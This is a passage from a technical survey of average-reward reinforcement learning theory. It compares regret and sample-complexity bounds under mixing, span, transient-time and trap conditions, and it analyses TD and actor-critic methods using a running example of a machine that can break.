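Three later papers built on POLITEX. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) relaxed the data requirement, so that only one known exploratory policy has to produce data varied enough for estimating values, but it still assumed uniform mixing. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) lowered the regret to T^(2/3), and *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Yin and colleagues, 2021) lowered it to √T. The √T bound holds with high probability, whereas MDP-OOMD's bound is on expected regret.

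Lazić and colleagues obtain the faster rate by estimating the running average of all past action values, so that data from earlier phases keep reducing the error. Because the policies change slowly, the total deviation of actual rewards from the gain also stays of order √T. Each phase then needs only about log T steps.

Their mixing assumption is that a single γ < 1 bounds the ergodicity coefficient of H_π, the transition matrix over state–action pairs, for every policy π. This coefficient is the largest value of ‖zᵀH_π‖₁ over all vectors z whose entries sum to 0 and whose absolute values sum to 1. The symbol γ usually stands for the discount factor, and it plays a similar role here, since the regret bound contains 1/(1 − γ)².

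The words "for every policy" add nothing to this assumption. The coefficient equals the largest total variation distance between two rows of H_π. A row gives the probabilities of the next state and of the action the policy then takes there. That action depends only on the next state, so two rows differ exactly as much as their next-state distributions do. The coefficient is therefore

max over (s, a) and (s′, a′) of ‖P(· | s, a) − P(· | s′, a′)‖_TV,

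whatever the policy. It is below 1 if and only if every two state–action pairs have some possible next state in common.

This condition is a severe restriction. It fails whenever two actions, anywhere in the MDP, lead with certainty to different states, so it excludes almost every deterministic environment. The example in which the operator can leave a broken machine alone violates it, because leaving the machine alone always leads to "broken" and careful work always leads to "working". The condition does allow transient states, which MDP-OOMD does not. On the original machine with p = 0.2 and q = 0, the coefficient is 0.8, but t_hit is infinite because "always careful" spends no time in "broken" in the long run.

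### Dropping uniform mixing

The second algorithm of Wei and colleagues, optimistic Q-learning, assumes only that the MDP is weakly communicating. It uses an artificial discount factor γ = 1 − 1/H, where H is a chosen horizon. All estimates start at H, the largest possible value. Each update adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent takes the action more often, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

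Discounting introduces an error, which the span of the optimal bias controls. Let V*(s) be the best discounted total from s. For every state,

|g* − (1 − γ)·V*(s)| ≤ (1 − γ)·sp(h*),

where sp(h*) is the span. Over T steps this error costs up to T·sp(h*)/H. Learning the discounted values costs about sp(h*)·√(H·S·A·T), which grows with H. The two losses balance when H is of order T^(1/3), ignoring S and A, and the regret is then of order T^(2/3). At T = 1,000,000 this means a discount factor of roughly 0.99.

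No mixing time appears because the proof depends only on optimal behaviour. Policies with several recurrent classes cause no problem, since the algorithm never has to estimate their values. It does need an upper bound on sp(h*) as an input, which again requires knowing something about how long recovery can take.

Later methods reached √T, as the table shows for regret up to logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Condition on the MDP | Regret | Required in advance |
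|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Q-learning (2019) | weakly communicating | sp(h*) · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | bound on sp(h*) |
| EE-QL (2020) | weakly communicating | order √T | a running estimate of g* that becomes accurate |
| UCB-AVG (2023) | weakly communicating | S⁵A² · sp(h*) · √T | bound on sp(h*) |
| Optimistic Q-learning (2024) | every policy reaches one common state in expected time at most H | H⁵S · √(AT) | H |

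Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced EE-QL in *A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret*. EE-QL needs an estimate of the optimal gain, which is a strong requirement because the optimal gain is part of what the algorithm has to learn. *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Xie, 2023) removes this requirement with UCB-AVG, which estimates differences in value between pairs of states and stores them on a graph. However, its regret bound contains the factor S⁵A², which is about 51 million with 20 states and 4 actions.

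Agrawal and Agrawal (2024), in *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*, describe UCB-AVG as only technically model-free. Their algorithm is closer to ordinary Q-learning and has a regret bound linear in S, but it is somewhat less general because the common state must be one that no policy can avoid. On the machine with p > 0, "working" is such a state. The three-room example has none, although it is unichain.

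Other work studies whether the Q-learning estimates themselves converge when the data come from one long run of a fixed policy. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, study a version that subtracts an estimate of the gain at every update to keep the estimates from drifting. They extend earlier convergence results from unichain MDPs to weakly communicating ones, including those where an optimal policy has several recurrent classes.

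The difficulty is that the Bellman equation then has many solutions. Suppose an operator can stay in either of two workshops for a reward of 0.8 per step, or spend a step moving to the other for no reward. Any difference in value between the workshops from −0.8 to 0.8 solves the equation. This example contradicts Wei and colleagues' statement that the solution is unique up to a constant in weakly communicating MDPs, but their proof works with any solution. Wan and colleagues prove that with probability 1 the estimates approach a bounded, connected set of solutions, each of which yields an optimal policy, but their theorem gives no convergence rate.

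Convergence rates still require stronger conditions. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (Chen and Nanda, 2025) proves the first finite-time bound for the latest estimate of Q-learning on a single run. After k steps, the expected squared error in span is of order 1/k, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not subtract the gain, so its estimates may drift, but at most logarithmically. Each state–action pair must have its own step size, which falls with the number of visits to that pair. With a shared step size, the most frequently updated entries would drift faster than the others and distort the differences between them.

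This theorem still relies on strong ergodicity. Chen and Nanda assume that the Bellman update is a contraction in span, and they give the sufficient condition that the largest total variation distance between next-state distributions is below 1. Lazić and colleagues impose the same condition through the ergodicity coefficient.

In *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace uniform mixing with reachability, which requires one state that every deterministic policy can reach from every start. They make the MDP "lazy", so that it stays in its current state with probability 1/2 at each step, which removes periodicity without changing the optimal policies. They then construct a distance specific to the MDP under which every update is a contraction. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε²,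 compared with 1/ε⁶ or 1/ε⁹ in earlier results without a contraction assumption.

The new measure contracts very slowly, however. If K is the longest expected time to reach the common state, the contraction factor is

(1 − 1/(K·2ᴷ))^(1/(K+1)).

It is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ below 1 at K = 10 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ below 1 at K = 50. This counts as a constant in the 1/ε² rate.

Weak communication remains the usual condition for regret bounds. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that most such bounds hold with high probability and adds a guarantee for expected regret. The method divides time into epochs of doubling length and restarts the learner from scratch at the beginning of each. Restarting is possible because the optimal gain does not depend on the state in which the previous epoch ended.

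### Where the relaxation ends

The proof for optimistic Q-learning uses weak communication only to ensure that the optimal gain g* is the same from every state and that the Bellman equation has a solution with finite span. In a finite MDP, the second condition follows from the first. The T^(2/3) bound therefore also holds for Bartlett and Tewari's two-state MDP, which is not weakly communicating because the agent can move to the better state but cannot return.

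The best gain is constant exactly when there are no traps. A trap makes the best gain vary by definition. Conversely, suppose the best gain varies, and let C be the set of states where it is lowest. No action in C can lead out of C with positive probability, because the agent could then reach a state with a higher gain, and its best expected gain from C would exceed the minimum. C is therefore closed, which makes it a trap.

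Beyond this point, the obstacle is the regret criterion rather than the proof technique. Bartlett and Tewari observe that regret guarantees are impossible for general MDPs "unless we modify our criterion", as Kearns and Singh did with the worst-start benchmark. We can quantify this impossibility using the safe and dangerous versions of the machine, which a learner cannot tell apart until the first breakage. Let x be the probability that, in the safe version, a learner uses "fast" at least k times in the first T/2 steps.

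- In the safe version, with probability 1 − x the learner works carefully on at least T/2 − k steps and loses 0.2 on each. Its expected regret is at least 0.2·(T/2 − k)·(1 − x).
- In the dangerous version, where each use of "fast" has a 0.1 chance of breaking the machine for good, the learner breaks it in the first half with probability at least x·(1 − 0.9ᵏ) and then loses 0.8 on each of at least T/2 steps. The extra reward from "fast" before the breakage is worth at most 2 on average.

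When k is large but still small compared with T, these bounds are close to 0.1·T·(1 − x) and 0.4·T·x. For any x, at least one of them is 0.08·T or more, so every learner, model-free or not, has regret proportional to T in at least one of the two versions.

The transition to this case is gradual. Bartlett and Tewari define the one-way diameter D_ow as the expected time the fastest policy needs to reach the state with the highest bias from the worst starting state. They sketch a proof that, for any learner, there is an MDP with a given D_ow on which regret is at least of order D_ow·√(SAT). Since regret cannot exceed T, this bound applies only when T is at least of order D_ow²·S·A. At that length the bound is of order T, so for a fixed T, a slow enough recovery leads to regret of the same order as a trap.

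Bartlett and Tewari's own algorithm, REGAL, also shows how hard it is to avoid needing to know a recovery time in advance. Its main version favours models with a small span, but choosing how strongly to favour them requires knowing how often the agent will visit each state in the coming episode. A second version needs an upper bound on the span. A third, REGAL.D, was meant to need neither, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found a mistake in the proof of its regret bound.

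## Sample bounds when a simulator is available

On a single stream of experience, no learner does well on both the safe and the dangerous version of the machine at p = 0, because the breakage that distinguishes them is permanent. With a simulator, a breakage uses up only one sample, so the learner can test "fast" safely. If "fast" breaks the machine with probability 0.1, then 44 queries of it produce at least one breakage with probability 99 per cent.

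The learner earns no reward while it samples, so theorists count samples instead of regret. They ask how many samples the learner needs to output, with high probability, a policy whose gain from every start state is within ε of the best possible from that state. This is more demanding than E3's worst-start benchmark. On the machine with p = 0, for example, the policy must earn at least 0.8 − ε from "working", even though every policy earns 0 from "broken". Most algorithms draw the same number n of samples for each state–action pair, S·A·n in total, and the theorems bound n up to constants and logarithmic factors.

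### Bounds in the uniform mixing time

Let τ be the uniform mixing time, the longest mixing time of any deterministic policy. Jin and Sidford (2020) proved that n of order τ²/ε² is enough, but their method also needed randomised policies to mix. *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (Jin and Sidford, 2021) dropped that requirement and reduced the order of n to τ/ε³ when τ exceeds 1/ε.

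The 2021 method solves a discounted problem instead. Let V be a policy's discounted total, so that (1 − γ)V is its discounted reward per step. The steps before the chain settles have a combined weight of about (1 − γ)τ, so (1 − γ)V differs from the gain by at most that order. With γ = 1 − ε/τ, the difference is of order ε. The learner then needs the discounted total only to within ε′ = ε/(1 − γ), which is a loose target because it equals τ. The best general algorithm for discounted MDPs uses 1/((1 − γ)³ε′²) samples per pair, and substituting gives

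1/((1 − γ)³ε′²) = 1/((1 − γ)ε²) = τ/ε³.

Jin and Sidford also proved that algorithms that fix their sample numbers in advance need at least τ/ε² samples in the worst case. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn matched this bound in their 2023 average-reward paper. The cubic dependence on 1/(1 − γ) comes from worst-case MDPs that change with γ. If every policy mixes within τ steps, τ/((1 − γ)²ε′²) samples are enough for the discounted problem, and the same substitution gives τ/ε² for the average-reward problem. An earlier algorithm had the same discounted rate but could not be used here because it needed at least 1/(1 − γ)³ samples at any accuracy. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn proved the rate for a different algorithm, which needs a minimum of only 1/(1 − γ) samples.

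### From the mixing time to the span

All these bounds depend on the slowest-mixing policy, even if no sensible operator would use it. In *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2022) ask why that policy should affect how hard it is to learn the best one. They replace τ with H, the span of the optimal bias, and assume only that the MDP is weakly communicating.

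H can be finite even when τ is infinite. In the example of the machine whose operator must order repairs, H is 0.8/0.2 = 4 if an ordered repair succeeds with probability 0.2 per step, but τ is infinite because of the policy that never orders one. Wang, Wang and Yang give a simpler example, in which the agent moves around a ring of states one at a time. The chain is periodic, so τ is infinite, while H is finite, and is 0 if all rewards are equal. If the agent has a small probability of staying put at each step, τ becomes finite but grows without bound as that probability approaches 0.

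In the other direction, they prove that H ≤ 8τ. The proof sums differences in expected reward whose bound halves every τ steps, as in the bound on relative values used to analyze MDP-OOMD. Zurek and Chen (2023), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, show that the mixing time of an optimal policy alone can replace τ in this inequality.

Wang, Wang and Yang also needed a reduction to discounting that does not involve every policy. A policy's gain from any state is an average of (1 − γ)V over the states it visits in the long run, so the gain and (1 − γ)V differ by at most the span of (1 − γ)V. (The paper wrongly states that every policy in a weakly communicating MDP has a constant gain, but the inequality does not need this.) The span only has to be bounded for optimal and nearly optimal policies, where it is of order (1 − γ)H plus a term for the error in the discounted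 solution. Setting γ = 1 − ε/H then gives H/ε³ samples, compared with their lower bound of H/ε².

Zurek and Chen's 2023 paper removed the remaining 1/ε factor by bounding the variance of the discounted total reward more tightly. The total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which by itself only bounds the variance by order 1/(1 − γ)². Dividing the run into blocks of H steps gives a smaller bound. Within a block, chance can change the reward collected by at most H and the value of the state reached by an amount of order H, so each block adds about H² to the variance. The discounted horizon contains about 1/(H(1 − γ)) blocks, so the variance is of order H/(1 − γ). The discounted problem then needs only H/((1 − γ)²ε′²) samples, and the average-reward problem H/ε².

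The same control is harder to get for the policy the learner computes from its estimated model. Uniform mixing would give it immediately. Zurek and Chen instead bound that policy's span by H plus the policy's estimation error, then solve the resulting inequality for the error.

The table shows the bounds on n, with an example for τ = 1,000, H = 10 and ε = 0.01. Zhang and Xie's entry comes from the 2023 paper that introduced UCB-AVG.

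| Bound on n | Example | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²/ε² | 10 billion | all policies mix, including randomised ones | Jin and Sidford, 2020 |
| τ/ε³ | 1 billion | all deterministic policies mix | Jin and Sidford, 2021 |
| τ/ε² | 10 million | all deterministic policies mix | Wang, Blanchet and Glynn |
| H/ε³ | 10 million | weakly communicating | Wang, Wang and Yang |
| H²/ε² | 1 million | weakly communicating | Zhang and Xie |
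| H/ε² | 100,000 | weakly communicating | Zurek and Chen, 2023 |

The reductions set γ using τ or H, or an upper bound on either. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) notes that most earlier model-free methods also need such a bound in advance. Estimating H from the samples does not always work, because for any n and T there are two four-state MDPs, with spans 1 and T, that a learner cannot reliably distinguish using n samples per state-action pair (Zurek and Chen, 2024). A learner can instead use the diameter, which can be estimated and is never smaller than H.

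### Traps and the transient time

The 2024 paper also drops the weakly communicating condition, and the span alone is then not enough to bound the number of samples needed. If the machine has p = 0 and q = 0, and "fast" breaks it with probability b, then "always careful" earns exactly its gain at every step, 0.8 from "working" and 0 from "broken", so H = 0. But the learner needs about 1/b samples of "fast" to see one breakage, and until then it cannot rule out that "fast" is safe. Zurek and Chen use a nearly identical example, in which the safe choice earns 0.5.

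They therefore add a transient-time parameter B. It is the largest expected number of steps, over all deterministic policies and start states, before the chain enters one of the policy's recurrent states. On this machine, "always careful" has no transient states, while "always fast" spends 1/b steps on average in "working" before the machine breaks, so B = 1/b. B is finite in every finite MDP. If τ is finite, B ≤ 4τ, because the stationary distribution gives transient states no weight and the bound on the chance of still being in one halves every τ steps.

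The older reduction fails on this machine in two ways. It requires the span of (1 − γ)V to be small for the optimal policy, but that span is 0.8 for every γ because the gain differs between the two states. It also sets γ too low. If b = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, and we round H up to 1 as these papers do, the reduction gives γ = 0.9, but "always careful" is the better policy under discounting only when γ is above 0.996. A planner using this γ would therefore choose "always fast" even if it knew all the transition probabilities.

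Zurek and Chen set γ = 1 − ε/(B + H) instead, which is 0.9999 here, and the planner chooses "careful". Their proof treats recurrent and transient states separately. Within a recurrent class of the discounted-optimal policy, every state can reach every other, so the best gain is constant and an argument based on H works. From a transient state, the policy reaches such a class within B steps on average. Those steps have a combined weight of at most (1 − γ)B ≤ ε, so the discounted value depends almost entirely on which class the policy reaches.

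The lower bound uses a four-state MDP in which the outcome of a decision can take a long time to arrive. In the first state, one action leads to a state that gives reward 1/2 forever. Every other action leaves the agent in place with probability 1 − 1/B, and otherwise moves it to a state that gives reward 1 forever or to one that gives reward 0 forever. Most of these other actions are slightly more likely to lead to the state with reward 0, so their gain is 1/2 − ε. In some versions of the MDP, one of them is slightly more likely to lead to the state with reward 1, so its gain is 1/2 + ε.

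To find that action, the learner must tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 − ε, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. Only one in every B samples contains a toss, because the rest return the first state, so the learner needs about B/ε² samples. The optimal bias is 0 in every version, and the difficulty is due entirely to B. Combining this result with the earlier lower bound in H gives a lower bound of (B + H)/ε².

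Zurek and Chen prove a matching upper bound of (B + H)/ε² for all finite MDPs. They had to change the variance argument because one transition out of a transient state can determine whether the reward is 1 forever or 0 forever, which makes the variance of the total discounted reward of order 1/(1 − γ)². Instead, they add up the typical size of the random change in value at each step, and use the fact that, on average, at most B steps are in transient states.

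The bounds match for the hardest MDP with a given B, but B can greatly overstate the difficulty of other MDPs. Suppose the operator can also leave a working machine idle for reward 0, and idling breaks it with probability one in a million. Then the policy "always idle" makes B a million, although no learner needs to estimate how often idling breaks the machine. Wang, Wang and Yang's objection to τ therefore also applies to B.

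In the hard MDP, B/ε² samples produce about 1/ε² permanent outcomes, or commitments, regardless of B. With B = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 samples and about 100 commitments. A software simulator can generate all of them, but if every sample came from a real machine, the learner would need about 100 machines, because each can commit only once. A single stream of experience likewise contains only one commitment. The time before commitment can appear in a learning bound only because the simulator lets the learner commit repeatedly. Lee and Ryu also assume a simulator for their sample bounds on policy gradients in multichain MDPs.

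### Constraints on a second average

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) extends the result to problems with a second signal, such as a safety score, whose long-run average must reach a threshold. The algorithm outputs a mixture, which picks one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it forever. If the second signal's average may fall short of the threshold by ε, the bound is again (B + H)/ε².

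Meeting the threshold exactly takes (B + H)/(ε²ζ²) samples, where ζ is a lower bound on how far the best achievable second average exceeds the threshold. To be sure of meeting it, the algorithm plans for a slightly higher threshold. Raising the threshold by x can reduce the reward by order x/ζ. To keep this loss to about ε, the algorithm can raise the threshold by only about εζ, and it must estimate both averages to that accuracy. With ζ = 0.1, exact compliance multiplies the number of samples by 100.

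The paper proves a lower bound of B/(ε²ζ²) samples per state-action pair for algorithms that sample all pairs equally often. In the hard MDPs used for the proof, each sample of the critical pair provides information of order ε²ζ²/B. A separate lower bound, stated in terms of H, also covers algorithms that choose their samples adaptively.

The upper bounds need stronger assumptions than those for unconstrained MDPs. H must bound the bias span of every deterministic policy, for both signals, and the paper assumes the variance bound that Zurek and Chen prove. On the machine with p = 0, the policy "always fast" has bias 1/b in the state "working", so this larger H already includes the time before a breakage.

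### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset is also safe while it learns, but it can't choose which states to sample. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) studies how much of an optimal policy's behaviour the data must cover. Only the states that the policy visits in the long run affect its gain, so covering those states might seem to be enough.

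They prove otherwise with a two-state example, restated here as a machine that earns 1 per step while it works. One way of running it never breaks it, and the other breaks it with probability 1/m at each step. When the machine is broken, the operator can do nothing or order a repair, which succeeds with probability 1/T at each step. The dataset has m samples of each action in the working state and T of each in the broken state. With probability about 0.37 × 0.37, or 14 per cent, no sample shows a change of state. The learner then has to guess in both states, and one guess in four combines the risky way of running the machine with never ordering a repair. That policy has gain 0, while the best policy has gain 1. The probability of this failure stays at about 3 per cent even if m is a billion.

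Here the machine can be repaired, so there is no trap. The loss becomes permanent only because the learner does not know how to recover. The full proof adds copies of the useless action so that randomising does not help. It also adds a tiny chance of recovery under every policy so that the MDP is unichain. Earlier bounds in terms of τ still hold for these examples but become useless because τ grows with m.

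A limited amount of data from transient states solves the problem. Let K be the longest expected time the optimal policy takes to reach a suitably chosen central state. If the dataset has about K² samples of the optimal action in every state, plus m samples divided according to the policy's stationary distribution, the loss in gain is at most of order √(S·H/m). Apart from logarithmic factors, the K² requirement does not grow with m, and the lower bound shows that order K samples would not be enough. For an operator who works carefully and orders every repair, with p = 0.01, K is 100, so the guarantee requires about 10,000 samples of ordering a repair, even though a careful operator may never need a repair. The algorithm does not need H or K as input.

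*Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) treats problems with too many states to list. The data can come from one long trajectory if it is β-mixing, which means that its distant parts are nearly independent. This mixing condition applies only to the process that produced the data. Both papers assume a weakly communicating MDP, so neither covers a machine that never breaks under careful use but can't be repaired once broken.

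## Geometric mixing in temporal-difference and actor-critic analyses

Estimating the value of one fixed policy is simpler than finding the best policy, because the learner makes no choices, but error bounds for learning from a single trajectory also rest on a mixing assumption. The standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, introduced by Richard Sutton in 1988. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in the 1990s that its estimates converge. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) gave the first sound error bounds for finitely many steps of one trajectory.

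### TD learning on one trajectory

The aim is to estimate V(s), the expected discounted total reward from state s under the policy. When there are too many states for a table, one describes each state by a short vector of features φ(s) and approximates V(s) by V_θ(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ, where θ is a vector of weights. After a transition from s_t to s_{t+1} with reward r_t, the simplest version of the method, TD(0), makes the update

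θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α · [r_t + γ·φ(s_{t+1})ᵀθ_t − φ(s_t)ᵀθ_t] · φ(s_t),

where α is the step size. The bracket compares the old estimate for s_t with a new one based on the reward and the next state. Only the weights of features present in s_t change.

Let g_t(θ) be the direction of this update and ḡ(θ) its average when s_t has the stationary distribution d. The estimates converge to the weights θ* at which ḡ is zero. TD is not gradient descent on any fixed error function, but Bhandari and colleagues show that the average update always has a component pointing towards θ*:

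(θ* − θ)ᵀ ḡ(θ) ≥ (1 − γ) · Σ_s d(s)·(V_θ*(s) − V_θ(s))².

The proof uses stationarity to ensure that s_t and s_{t+1} have the same distribution. If every sample were an independent draw from that distribution, the expected update would be exactly ḡ(θ_t), and the rest of the proof would follow the textbook analysis of stochastic gradient descent.

On a trajectory, the current estimate and the current sample depend on the same past. Suppose the "always fast" operator has repair probability p = 0.01, and the only feature equals 1 in both states. A breakage then lasts 100 steps on average, and each update during it lowers a positive estimate, so when the estimate is low, the machine is probably still broken and the next reward will probably be 0. The expected update given the estimate therefore differs from ḡ.

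### The look-back argument

To control this dependence, Bhandari and colleagues assume uniform ergodicity, with constants m > 0 and ρ < 1 such that, for every start state s and every t,

‖P(s_t ∈ · | s_0 = s) − d‖_TV ≤ m · ρᵗ.

This holds for every finite chain that is irreducible (each state leads to each other state) and aperiodic.

The algorithm is also modified with a projection step. Whenever an update makes θ longer than a chosen radius R, this step scales it back to length R. R must be at least the length of θ*. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and rewards have size at most r_max, no update direction is then longer than G = r_max + 2R.

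The proof follows the squared distance from θ_t to θ*. Dependence between samples adds 2α·ζ_t(θ_t) to it at each step, where

ζ_t(θ) = (g_t(θ) − ḡ(θ))ᵀ(θ − θ*).

For a fixed θ, the expectation of ζ_t(θ) is zero once the chain is stationary. For the actual estimate θ_t it need not be, and the proof bounds it by looking back τ steps:

1. Replace θ_t by the older estimate θ_{t−τ}. Each update moves the estimate by at most αG, so it has moved by at most ταG since then. Moving θ by a distance x changes ζ_t by at most 6Gx, so the replacement costs at most 6G²ατ.
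2. Treat the current sample as nearly stationary. The older estimate depends on the past only, and any link between it and the current sample runs through the state at step t − τ. By the mixing assumption, that state affects the distribution of s_t by at most mρ^τ. Since ζ_t never exceeds 2G² in size, the expectation of ζ_t(θ_{t−τ}) is at most 4G²·mρ^τ.
3. Choose τ as the smallest number of steps for which mρ^τ ≤ α. The two costs then add up to at most G²(4 + 6τ)α.

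A longer look-back weakens the dependence but gives the estimate more time to move. Geometric mixing keeps the required look-back τ short, because τ grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For "always fast" at p = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ, so a step size of 0.001 requires τ = 28. After multiplication by 2α, the dependence adds a term of order τα² to the squared error. Ordinary noise adds a term of order α², so the dependence multiplies the noise by roughly τ.

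### How the features enter the bound

The inequality for ḡ concerns errors in predicted values. Turning it into a statement about the weights requires the feature covariance matrix, Σ_s d(s)·φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. Let ω be its smallest eigenvalue. Changing the weights by a vector v changes the predictions by at least ω‖v‖² in mean square under the stationary distribution. If ω is zero, some nonzero change in the weights has no effect on the predictions for states with positive stationary probability.

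With one feature per state, ω is the smallest d(s). The "always careful" policy has ω = 0 even on a repairable machine, because the long-run fraction of time it spends in "broken" is zero. Bhandari and colleagues assume ω > 0, on the grounds that one can remove redundant or irrelevant features beforehand.

With a small enough constant step size, their bound on the expected squared error after T steps is

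e^(−2α(1−γ)ωT) · ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² + α · G²(9 + 12τ) / (2(1 − γ)ω).

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second is the effect of noise. The mixing time appears only in the noise term, while a small ω makes both terms larger. With step sizes that shrink as 1/(ω(1 − γ)t), which require knowing ω, the error in predicted values falls as τ/(ωT), ignoring G, the discount factor and a logarithm.

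Another version uses the step size 1/√T and bounds the average squared error in the predictions, weighted by d, by

[‖θ_0 − θ*‖² + G²(9 + 12τ)] / (2(1 − γ)√T).

This formula does not contain ω, but G depends on the radius R. The only general bound the paper gives for the length of θ* is 2r_max/(√ω·(1 − γ)^(3/2)). Setting R by that bound makes the formula depend on ω, since G² then grows as 1/ω.

### TD for average reward

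The average-reward version of TD drops the discount factor and, like average-reward Q-learning, subtracts a running estimate ĝ of the gain. The bracket in the update becomes

r_t − ĝ_t + φ(s_{t+1})ᵀθ_t − φ(s_t)ᵀθ_t.

The factor 1 − γ, which guaranteed progress in the discounted proof, is zero in the average-reward setting, and the data determine the values only up to an added constant. Kim, Cho and Laber (2025), in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, therefore measure the error only in directions that do not shift every value equally. If the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, an earlier result guarantees a positive margin Δ in those directions, which replaces (1 − γ)ω. In the simplest version of the algorithm, Δ is half the mean squared change in predicted value from one step to the next, minimised over weight vectors of length 1.

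For "always fast" with one feature per state, Δ = 0.2p/(0.1 + p), which is 0.1 at p = 0.1 and about 0.002 at p = 0.001. The algorithm can learn the difference in value between the two states only if the chain keeps moving between them.

Earlier analyses allowed only step sizes below a limit that depended on Δ and the mixing time. Kim and colleagues remove this limit by making the update implicit, so that the new weights appear on both sides of the equation. Solving for them gives the usual update with the step size reduced from β to β/(1 + β‖φ(s_t)‖²). In the general version, an eligibility trace, a decaying sum of past feature vectors, replaces φ(s_t). With a constant step size, the error falls geometrically to a level of order βτ. The analysis also covers step sizes that decay as t^(−s) for any s between 0 and 1.

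In an experiment with 100 states, the standard algorithm became unstable as the step size approached 2, while the implicit one remained stable up to 3, the largest value tested. The implicit algorithm's error still grew once the step size passed about 0.3.

The analysis keeps the projection step and still assumes an irreducible, aperiodic chain. It also depends on Δ, because the gain step size must exceed the weight step size by a factor of about 1/Δ. For "always fast" that factor is 10 at p = 0.1 and 505 at p = 0.001. The experiments used a factor of 1, so the theorem may not cover them.

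### Actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method evaluates a policy and improves it at the same time. The critic uses TD to estimate the values of the current policy. The actor uses these estimates to adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases its gain.

The look-back argument must be extended here because the last τ transitions came from τ slightly different policies. The usual remedy is to compare the real chain with an imagined one that starts from the real state at step t − τ and keeps that step's policy fixed. After τ steps, the imagined chain's state distribution is within mρ^τ of that policy's stationary distribution. The real chain differs from the imagined one only because the actor has changed the policy. If one actor step changes the policy by order b, then j steps change it by order jb, and the differences between the chains add up to order τ²b. The critic's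 target θ* also changes with the policy, so analyses often let the actor take smaller steps than the critic.

The same constants must therefore work for every policy the actor might reach. The typical assumption is that

‖P(s_t ∈ · | s_0 = s, π) − d_π‖_TV ≤ m · ρᵗ

for all start states s and all policies π in the class, together with one positive lower bound on ω, or on its average-reward counterpart, for the whole class.

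Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a representative bound in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*. The actor's step sizes fall as t^(−3/5) and the critic's as t^(−2/5). Up to logarithmic factors, the method takes on the order of ε^(−2.5) steps to find a policy whose expected squared gradient norm is at most ε plus an error due to the critic's limited features. A small gradient means only that small changes to the policy would gain little, so a much better policy may still exist.

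In the machine example, the condition on ω can fail even though uniform mixing holds. Let p = 0.2 and q = 0, and let the policy use "fast" with probability x. The distance to the stationary distribution is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.1x at every step, so m = 1 and ρ = 0.8 work for every policy. But with one feature per state, ω is the share of time spent in "broken", which is 0.1x/(0.2 + 0.1x). It falls from 0.33 at x = 1 to 0.005 at x = 0.01 and to zero at x = 0. Since p is below 0.4, "always careful" is the best policy, so the condition fails as the actor approaches the optimum. The actor needs the value of a broken machine to determine that "fast" is a bad choice, but the critic gets less and less data about that value. Ganesh and Aggarwal's actor-critic method for unichain MDPs does allow states that a policy leaves for good.

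### Weaker assumptions for discounted TD

Practitioners do not normally project the weights, so several authors have tried to prove similar bounds without this step. The difficulty is that the look-back argument needs to limit how far the estimate moves in τ steps, and without a projection the size of an update depends on the estimate itself. Mitra (2024), in *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, solves this by induction. Suppose the expected squared error has stayed below some bound B so far. Dependence between samples then adds at most order τα²B to the next squared error, while the pull towards θ* reduces a squared error of B by about 2α(1 − γ)ωB. If

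α ≤ (1 − γ)ω/(Cτ)

for a fixed constant C of at least 8, the pull is the stronger effect and the error stays below B. With a suitable step size and a weighted average of the estimates, the squared prediction error falls as τ/(ω²T), up to logarithmic factors and the discount factor.

This removes the projection, but choosing the step size now requires knowing τ as well as ω. The upper limit on the step size can also be very small. For "always fast" with γ = 0.9, one feature per state and C = 8, the limit is about 0.00017 at p = 0.1 and about 0.000001 at p = 0.001.

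Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid both the projection and any dependence on ω. They divide the usual step size of 1/√t by logarithmic factors so that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. This keeps the accumulated noise bounded, and the expected squared norm of the weights stays bounded without any pull of strength ω. The prediction error falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

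The chain must still be irreducible and aperiodic, and the run length T must satisfy log T ≥ 2/log³(1/ρ), where ρ is the mixing rate. This requires about 400 steps at ρ = 0.5, and about 10⁷⁸ for "always fast" at p = 0.1, where ρ = 0.8. The final bound has no factor that depends on mixing, but for most chains it applies only to runs too long to carry out.

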